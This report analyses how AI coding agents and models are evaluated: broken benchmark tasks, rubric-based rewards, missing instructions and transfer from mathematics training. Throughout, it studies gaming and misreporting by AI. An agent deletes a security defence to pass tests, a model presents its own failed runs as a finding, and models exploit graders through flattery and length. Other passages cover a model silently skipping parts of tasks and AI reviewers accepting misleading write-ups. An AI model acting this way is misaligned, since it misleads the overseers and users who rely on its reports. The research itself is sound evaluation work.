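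OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, because nobody studied the 445 unflagged tasks as closely.

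| Fault in the task | What goes wrong | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A working patch fails because it lacks an unmentioned detail | False reject |
| Underspecified description | A patch fails because it lacks a requirement nobody could infer | False reject |
| Misleading description | A patch that follows the description fails | False reject |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete patch passes | False accept |

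The engineers and the agents differed most over low coverage. The engineers chose that label more often than any other on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so on 4.1%. This may be because reviewers can find an unfair test by reading it, but have to work out for themselves which tests are missing.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least 75 broken tasks. Either the tests were too weak to fail it, or it guessed or had memorised what they required.

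METR's study assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, because they accepted a failed patch for only 1 of the 27 tasks METR checked. This result may be compatible with OpenAI's audits, even though they found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. A sample of 27 tasks is too small to rule out an acceptance rate as high as 19%, and a patch that fails an unfair test may have other faults that a maintainer would reject. METR also got similar results when it corrected for wrongly failed patches.

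Adding stricter tests catches more incomplete patches but may also reject more valid ones. Brand and Denain observe that a task would become harder or even impossible if only the original human fix could pass the extra tests.

### Proving that a description and its tests conflict

In the worst case, no patch can satisfy both the description and the tests. An agent in this position may cheat, like the one that deleted a security defence. Biyani and Dvijotham built SpecGuard to find such conflicts before an agent starts work. One AI model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour in Lean. A second translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two versions, and Lean checks whether they contradict each other.

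For example, one task requires Django to print years with four digits, so the year 1 becomes "0001", but an altered test checks for "001". SpecGuard writes a rule that pads every year to four digits, applies it to the year 1 and compares the result with the test's expected output. Lean then confirms that any program that follows the rule must fail the test.

Biyani and Dvijotham ran the system on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the description. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected the conflict in 57.0% of them and produced a Lean proof for 51.1%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% and gave no verdict on 34.9%. When the same model read each task without the system and voted five times, it wrongly cleared 39.8%.

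Whether SpecGuard could prove a conflict depended heavily on what the formal version had to represent.

| What determines the right answer | Tasks | Conflict proved | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of changing states | 18 | 68.5% | 5.6% |
| The stated inputs alone | 81 | 63.4% | 0.8% |
| The behaviour of the surrounding framework | 202 | 51.0% | 8.6% |
| Something outside the available software | 5 | 40.0% | 26.7% |
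| Particular data or files in the project | 28 | 25.0% | 27.4% |
| A long or complicated algorithm | 15 | 17.8% | 2.2% |

The system mostly reached no verdict on tasks with complicated algorithms, so a more capable system with more time might reach one. It reached far more wrong verdicts on tasks that depended on a project's own data, because it had to reconstruct the setting and often did so incorrectly.

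In 51 of the tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned. One description was about stacking matrices, but the altered test changed an expected result of multiplying them from 6 to 8. SpecGuard gave no verdict, which Biyani and Dvijotham consider correct because the description does not determine the right answer. SpecGuard still reported a proof in 32.0% of runs on such tasks, so some of its formal versions must have used information from outside the description, such as the existing code.

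Because Lean cannot check the translations, Biyani and Dvijotham audited 60 of the proofs and found 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. One proof reached the right verdict without comparing anything with the altered test. Of the 22 conflicts from real projects, the system proved eight, detected one without proving it, missed one and gave no verdict on 12.

SpecGuard checks for contradictions, but many faulty tasks contain only omissions. Leaving out the name `get_annotation` creates no contradiction, since a patch can follow the description and also use that name. Low-coverage tests do not contradict the description either, because a complete patch passes them. Formal methods can settle a dispute about something the description determines, but a person or a model still has to notice what the description leaves out.

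### Grading work that has no tests

Most professional work has no tests to pass, so Epoch AI graded AI models by hand on tasks from its own work. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric based on what Epoch expects of its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

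Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65% each, but this does not mean they could do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that every one of these pieces of work would have been sent back if an employee had submitted it, and that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria.

A rubric can also give too little weight to a single serious mistake. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited their output length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled readers however good the rest of the work was.

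The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a chart with too much information, while a designer produced a simple one. This fits the occupational index, which rates tasks with disputed standards as harder for AI to learn, though 11 tasks are too few to test it.

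Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the evaluation difficult, but it also means the average score understates how much of the work machines can do.

Epoch's November report on newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models, however, reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings.

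These grades differ from the models' standing on benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives the index scores for the two October leaders, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the score for Fable 5.2.

| Model | Benchmark index | Average grade on Epoch's work |
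|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Small differences on the index mean little, since Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166. But both companies' models gained roughly eight points or more between the rounds, and only Anthropic's model got a better grade. Changes in the tasks or the grading could explain some of that, but not why two models with similar index scores were 17 points apart in the same round. With so few tasks, a few bad results could account for much of that difference, so the comparison shows that the index can miss something important but not how often it does.

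### Missing tests or a matter of taste

One explanation for the gap between test scores and acceptance is that maintainers apply ordinary requirements that nobody has turned into tests. Some would be easy to check automatically. In METR's smaller study, three of the four patches that passed the tests had problems with formatting or types, which many projects already use programs to detect. Maintainers can usually write a test for a bug too, but only after someone has found it.

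Another explanation is that acceptance depends on context and taste, such as where a project is heading or how much extra code is worth adding for a small feature. The best evidence for this is that the maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 human patches, though someone on the same project had accepted each one when it was merged. Even improved tests, if they always gave the same patch the same verdict, would contradict one of the two decisions in each of these cases.

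However, those 15 rejections may have had causes other than taste. A project's standards may have become stricter since the merge, and a newer set of tests could include the stricter rules. The reviewers also lacked the usual automatic checks. METR cannot separate these causes from real disagreement, because it split scikit-learn's patches between the two maintainers instead of having both review the same ones.

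Much of the disagreement over human patches seems to have concerned finishing touches. Maintainers rated these patches 90% ready on average, and rated about 85% of them at least 80% ready. When METR repeated its comparison counting patches rated at least 80% ready as successes, the raw gap between test scores and maintainers' verdicts on the machine patches fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. The gap should have shrunk much more if finishing touches had been the main problem with the machine patches as well.

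Most of the gap therefore seems to come from larger faults, which maintainers saw more often in machine patches even though they did not know who had written them. This strengthens the case for better tests, but people can agree on a fault without being able to write a rule for it. Most designers would probably agree that Fable 5.1's chart was cluttered, but a limit on the number of labels would also reject some good charts.

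An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Several maintainers of one project would write down every standard they could think of, and engineers would turn the list into tests and other automatic checks. The maintainers would then independently review a mix of new patches and patches they had reviewed months earlier. Researchers would compare how often the maintainers agreed with one another, with their own earlier verdicts and with the checks.

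Suppose any two maintainers agreed on 90% of the patches. If the checks also agreed with each maintainer on about 90%, the missing standards could evidently be written down. If the checks agreed with each maintainer on only 70%, the maintainers would share a standard that they had not been able to express. But if the maintainers agreed with one another on only 70%, there would be no single standard for the checks to capture. Giving some reviewers the project's plans and past discussions, and others only the patch, would show how much of the disagreement came from missing context.

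The experiment should also let AI agents revise their patches until the patches pass the new checks. If agents passed more of the checks but maintainers did not accept their patches more often, the longer list of standards would still be only a proxy for what maintainers want.

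## Whether machines can supply the judgement a specification leaves out

A project's maintainers apply standards that nobody has turned into tests, and writing them all down would take up time that automation is meant to save. AI systems might supply the missing standards in several ways. An agent could infer what a person left unsaid. Developers could train a model against a learned score, such as an AI judge's grades on a rubric, instead of asking a person to judge every result. Or a model trained only on tasks with a reliable checker might develop abilities that carry over to tasks without one.

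### Agents with part of their instructions missing

To test inference, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks that agents could already do, at least in part, and deleted some of the instructions. They removed four kinds of information:

- **Goal:** what to produce, as in "write the summary" with no word on what it should summarise.
- **Constraint:** a limit or a rule, as in "list the top customers" without saying whether revenue or number of orders decides.
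- **Input:** which file, database or tool to use.
- **Context:** background knowledge, such as who belongs to "the team".

Pu and colleagues had an AI model split each set of instructions into pieces and estimate how much the agent needed each piece and how easily the agent could guess it. They then deleted one or two pieces and had agents attempt the shortened task several times. Some deletions produce a different task that is still clear, so they screened these out. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", for example, an agent that lists everyone has done nothing wrong.

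This left 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks. The comparison is simplest on MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use software tools, because each of its 100 shortened tasks comes from a different original. Agents attempted these tasks with and without access to a simulated user, an AI model that had the full instructions and answered only questions about the deleted parts. The table shows the share of tasks that each of four of the five models solved at least once in three attempts.

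| Model | Full instructions | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking helped every model, but none got back to its original score. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every attempt but solved only 74%. An AI judge found faults in how it asked in 97% of those attempts, most often that it packed several questions into one. Gemini 3 Flash often didn't ask when it needed to.

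Pu and colleagues chose 50 of the 100 tasks because agents had failed every trial without the missing information, so the drop from 100% to 47% does not measure how often ordinary requests fail. However, counting a task as solved after one success in three attempts raises the scores of agents that guess. If a missing detail has four equally likely values and the agent guesses afresh each time, it has a 58% chance of being right at least once in three attempts, but only a 25% chance on the single attempt a real user would see.

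The agents could infer some kinds of missing information better than others. Without asking, Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the tasks with missing context, but only 42% of those with a missing goal, 41% with a missing input and 37% with a missing constraint. The context figure apparently comes from only 12 tasks, but the other models showed the same pattern. A model's training data often includes background knowledge but not a particular customer's spending limit.

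Vague instructions could do more harm than missing ones. When the researchers replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often confidently chose the wrong file. When they deleted the reference, agents were more likely to notice the gap. Real requests are full of phrases like "the file", so this result is worrying for anyone who hopes that agents will know when to ask.

Agents did ask fewer questions when the user was described as busy. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described a user who was waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The questions to the executive raised the share of intermediate steps completed by about two-thirds as much, though there were fewer than half as many of them.

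### What people leave unsaid to a robot

Pu and colleagues chose which information to delete, whereas Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, studied what people leave out on their own. They showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 physical tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give someone else for each task, which produced 750 instructions.

Each movement in a task has an action, an object and a destination. Xu and Wu measured the share of these parts that an instruction mentions, the share it names directly, and the number of movements it describes separately, divided by the number required. For example, putting a banana and an apple in a bowl takes two movements, with six parts in total. "The fruit should be in the bowl" mentions four parts and leaves out both actions. It directly names only the two destinations, because the listener has to look at the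 table to see what "the fruit" is. It also describes the two movements as one.

For tasks with a single movement, people mentioned 95% of the parts and named 89% directly. For tasks with three or more movements, they mentioned 74%, named only 27% directly, and separately described about one in five of the required movements. Their instructions grew only from 9.1 words to 15.8. People therefore leave more unsaid in longer tasks, where an agent has the most decisions to get right.

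Xu and Wu then tested how well robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, handle less explicit instructions. The table shows how the best of three models, π0.5, performed on 120 simulated tasks when the instruction became less explicit in one respect. All these instructions still listed the movements one by one.

| Instruction | Success rate | Loss in percentage points |
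|---|---|---|
| Names every action, object and destination | 38.0% | – |
| Describes objects and places so that the robot has to look for them | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| States the result instead of the action | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Leaves out the objects and destinations | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| States only a purpose or preference | 22.8% | 15.2 |

The robot's success rate fell slightly when the missing information was visible in the scene, and much more when the robot had to work out what the person wanted. Using one phrase to cover several movements, such as putting all the yellow objects in a bin, also reduced success, from 23.5% to 13.1% on 50 tasks.

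Not all of these failures are misunderstandings. The robot still failed 62% of the time with complete instructions, and it succeeded more often when given the same commands one at a time. A language model that rewrote the person's request as a list of simple commands might close part of the gap. Comparing the robot with people following the same 750 instructions would show how much of the difficulty comes from the instructions and how much from the robot.

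### When only the user knows

In both experiments, machines did best when the missing information was in their training data or in front of the camera, and worst when it was what one particular person wanted. Machines can therefore infer some of what people would otherwise have to write, but someone still has to state the preferences that machines can't infer.

Asking is a good way to get them, because answering one question takes less effort than writing a complete specification. But the simulated user always knew the answer, whereas a real user may not have decided yet, like the app owner who discovers an objection only after seeing a proposal. If tenants and homeowners would answer differently, somebody also has to decide whom the agent should ask.

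A stronger model might recover many of the deleted constraints without asking. That result would need careful interpretation, because a model that has learned how much most travellers will pay for a flight can still be wrong about an unusual traveller. A better test would use real requests and have the senders privately record what they had in mind. Researchers would then count the agent's wrong assumptions and needless questions. If both counts were low, including for people with unusual preferences, users could safely leave much more unsaid than they can now.

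### Gains from learned scores

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested what happens when developers optimise hard for a learned score. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

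Developers hoped that rubrics would be harder to exploit, because a list of explicit criteria gives less weight to superficial features such as length or formatting. Early results were encouraging. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

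| What the AI judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric, only an overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A reference answer to compare with | 31.7% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A machine could therefore write a rubric about as useful as a human one, but only if it had a good answer to work from. In these runs the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark, so the machine also decided how to weigh the criteria against each other. In the main experiments, this worked better than scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores with fixed weights. Using one general rubric for every question worked badly because it missed what mattered in each case.

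In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the final test. An improvement could partly mean that the trained model had learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because human experts judged the outcome. The researchers wanted a model to write better research plans, but testing every plan by carrying it out would have taken far too long. Instead, an AI model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. Some criteria repeated requirements in the goal, and others covered things the goal did not mention, such as a rule for deciding when to stop revising. A copy of the model from before training then graded plans using these criteria, while the model in training saw only the goal.

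Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria. This shows that a machine can recover many unstated requirements from finished work and train another machine to meet them. Nobody carried out the plans, so we don't know whether the preferred ones would have produced better research. A plan that solves the problem in a different and better way may also score poorly against criteria taken from a published paper. Goel and colleagues leave judgements about the novelty and value of research to people.

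In creative writing, the results depend heavily on the judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model and had three AI judges rate its stories on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. All three rated the trained model above the untrained one, but its lead was 577 points with GPT-5.2 as judge, 524 with DeepSeek V3.2 and only 105 with Claude Opus 4.5. In chess, a 577-point lead means winning about 97% of the time, and a 105-point lead means winning about 65%. *RISE-RL* (2026) started from a model of the same size and found that ordinary rubric training made its writing less coherent and worse in style, though a modified method improved every quality measured.

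### Learning to please the grader

Gao's rising and falling curve has since appeared with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared a model's training score with the verdicts of a separate judge. The training score kept improving, while the judge's score peaked and then fell, by 22 points on one set of research questions. Consistent harshness in the judge would not explain the fall, because it would have lowered the whole curve. But the judge was an imperfect measure of quality too, and its errors might have changed as the answers changed.

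In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens. They trained models on medical and scientific questions using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading AI models from different companies checked the grader's decisions but played no part in training.

The panel is a reasonable stand-in for experts in applying criteria. Its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with human graders in medicine and science, about the same as human graders' agreement with one another. On answers from the untrained model, the strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

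Mahmoud and colleagues then counted how many of the criteria that a model had just learned to meet, according to its grader, were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak grader in medicine, the share rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader was therefore much less reliable once a model was optimising against it than its 83% agreement before training had suggested.

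The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. For example, if a criterion required an answer to recommend a test and explain why, a grader might credit the recommendation alone. Graders also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a passage on the right topic that did not make the required point. Better graders should reduce all these errors.

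But a better grader could not fix the rubrics. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

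The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being accurate or leaving something out. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria for useful facts and one for avoiding false claims, all with equal weight. An answer that includes four of the facts and makes no false claims scores 50%. A longer version that adds three more facts, some padding and one false claim scores 70%, even though a patient might be better off with the shorter answer.

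This is the problem of unstated constraints again, because listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the weights and retrain. All the judges were also AI models, so they might all rate short answers more highly than physicians would.

### Keeping a learned score honest

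Some remedies need little human effort. *Rubric Dropout* removes some criteria at random at each training step, so that a model cannot rely on one template that satisfies every criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test environment in which researchers give a grader a known bias and study how models learn to exploit it. The usual exploits are flattery, self-praise and long-windedness.

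Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training that does not require an outside judge. They compared the probability the model assigned to an answer with and without the rubric in its context. The difference shrank as the model learned to meet the criteria without being shown them. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the grader's score kept rising. However, this signal measures how well a model has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot reveal that the rubric leaves out accuracy or brevity.

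Learned scores therefore greatly reduce the number of verdicts people have to give, but people must still decide what a score should reward and check that it still rewards this after training. Someone has to provide the reference answers or papers, notice when answers have become long and inaccurate, and choose how heavily to penalise a missing fact compared with a false one. Two physicians may disagree about the penalties, and a panel of AI judges can only predict which physician more people would support.

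A version of Goel and colleagues' expert comparison could test whether this oversight could be reduced. Experts would compare answers from several stages of training without knowing which stage each came from. If they kept preferring later answers as the score rose, even after much longer training than usual, people could safely leave more of the checking to machines. If their preference peaked while the score and the AI panel's ratings kept rising, adding more AI judges would not be enough.

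### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

If training on checkable tasks improved every kind of work, developers would have less need for learned scores. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics. They trained one with RLVR, rewarding each correct final answer, and two others to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

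The RLVR version improved from an average of 30% to 51% on other reasoning tasks, such as programming and planning. On tasks that need little reasoning, it improved from 46% to 53%, while the two versions trained by imitation fell to 21% and 29%. All three versions were trained only on mathematics, so the training method made a large difference.

However, most of the RLVR version's gain on the second group came from one test, in which a model answers questions about a passage. Its score for following instructions barely changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%. Every task in the study had a checkable answer, so the results show that skills carry over between checkable tasks, but not whether they carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

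In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. Some copies received mathematics problems and others ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a rule that checked the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The last two columns of the table show how often an AI judge preferred each copy's answers to a fixed competitor's on two sets of open-ended requests.

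| Training | Mathematics test (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked by a rule | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, learned score | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, learned score | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable mathematics improved open-ended answers, but less than chat training did. The gain was 45% as large on AlpacaEval and 71% as large on Arena-Hard. More checkable problems did not close the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on about 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, below the 34.8% from a run with 1,000 chat prompts and a quarter of the training steps.

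The bottom row is perhaps the most surprising, because a model never rewarded against a correct answer did almost as well at mathematics as one trained on it. Skills evidently carry over in both directions, at least in small models. But the learned score already contained human judgement, since the reward model was trained on people's preferences.

The comparison also favours that score because the score predicts preferences, and an AI judge's preferences decide the result. Chat training still came out ahead under a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by smaller margins (21.9% to 8.9% on AlpacaEval and 40.5% to 32.8% on Arena-Hard). A base model has had little training in answering requests, so some of the benefit of mathematics training may have come from learning to give a proper answer at all.

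Other results are mixed. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trained models on a word-association task. The largest improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, but the two smaller models' vocabulary narrowed in one test. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly restored abilities that earlier training on worked examples had damaged. This can't explain Huan and colleagues' results, because their model didn't have that earlier training, but many commercial models do have it.

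Transfer therefore gives developers some improvement on tasks they cannot check, without training on those tasks. They still need a person, or a score based on people's judgements, to measure that improvement. The case for relying on transfer would be much stronger if experts, judging blind, rated a model trained only on checkable tasks as highly as one trained on judgements from their own field. The test should include questions where a fluent answer can be wrong, because AI judges are least trustworthy on those.

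### The cost of always answering

Training on checkable answers can also teach habits that are harmful elsewhere. In the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that RLVR works on checkable tasks but argue that reports often overstate what it achieves.

One drawback of training models to reason is that they rarely decline to answer afterwards, even when they are likely to be wrong. On a set of factual questions, a model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 unanswered before this training and only 63 after it. Its accuracy on the questions that both versions attempted hardly changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%. A version trained only to imitate worked solutions left 76 unanswered, so RLVR is not the only cause. The drawback is also avoidable. DeepSeek-R1 answered far more questions than the model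 it was built from too, but it was more accurate on the questions both answered, and its confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

A simple reward explains why models might learn to guess. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing is worthwhile however unsure the model is. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

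p > k / (1 + k).

Suppose a model gains one point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one and scores zero for not answering. To maximise its expected score, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure if k = 1, and when it is more than 90% sure if k = 9. A program can apply any value of k, but someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the right value differs between a quiz and a medical diagnosis.

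Tu and colleagues also show that measured gains can be misleading. A small model with a reported score of 46.7% on a mathematics contest scored 30.9% when they tested it under standard conditions. Some models had apparently seen test questions before. The base model that Huan and colleagues used correctly answered 58% of the problems in MATH500 after reading only the first 80% of each question, but none of the problems in a newer contest from 2025. Its improvement on the 2025 contest, from 9.3% to 38.0%, is therefore better evidence of mathematical skill than its improvement on MATH500.

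### Reports from work that is hard to check

The experiments on transfer mostly used short questions and small models. The most detailed account of leading models working on long projects is Redwood Research's post from April 2026, in which one researcher described working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on unusually difficult projects. The account is observational, with no control group and no count of how often each problem occurred. Newer models have since replaced both Opus models.

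In this researcher's experience, the models oversold their work most on tasks that a program could not easily check. When asked to reproduce and extend a published experiment, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. If the researcher then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it had not. On conceptual and writing tasks that were very hard to check, the models hardly seemed to try. Epoch AI's graders similarly found that newer models tended to keep their first attempt at research tasks.

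Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped in simple cases. But reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. Cheating attempts could look better to them than honest ones that had achieved more. If this is common, it is a problem for learned scores as well as for transfer, because an AI judge that accepts such write-ups would reward them during training.

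The researcher suspects the habit began because graders of hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked finished. The researcher gives a 70% chance that the problems described in the post will be greatly reduced within a year, but expects similar ones to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is about as hard as doing the work. The researcher also acknowledges that some of the examples may show a lack of ability instead of a tendency to mislead.

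An experiment could separate those explanations. Researchers would choose long projects that appear impossible to check but have an answer the researchers keep hidden, such as a laboratory's finished but unpublished study. They would tell some copies of a model that a program would check every part of the work, and tell others to expect only a quick reading. They would then compare what each copy claimed to have done with what it did. If the copies that expected a quick reading skipped more and admitted less, the model would be adjusting its effort to the grader, and people would have to keep inspecting the work that is hardest to check. If both groups fell short equally and said so, the main problem would be ability, which developers have been much better at improving.
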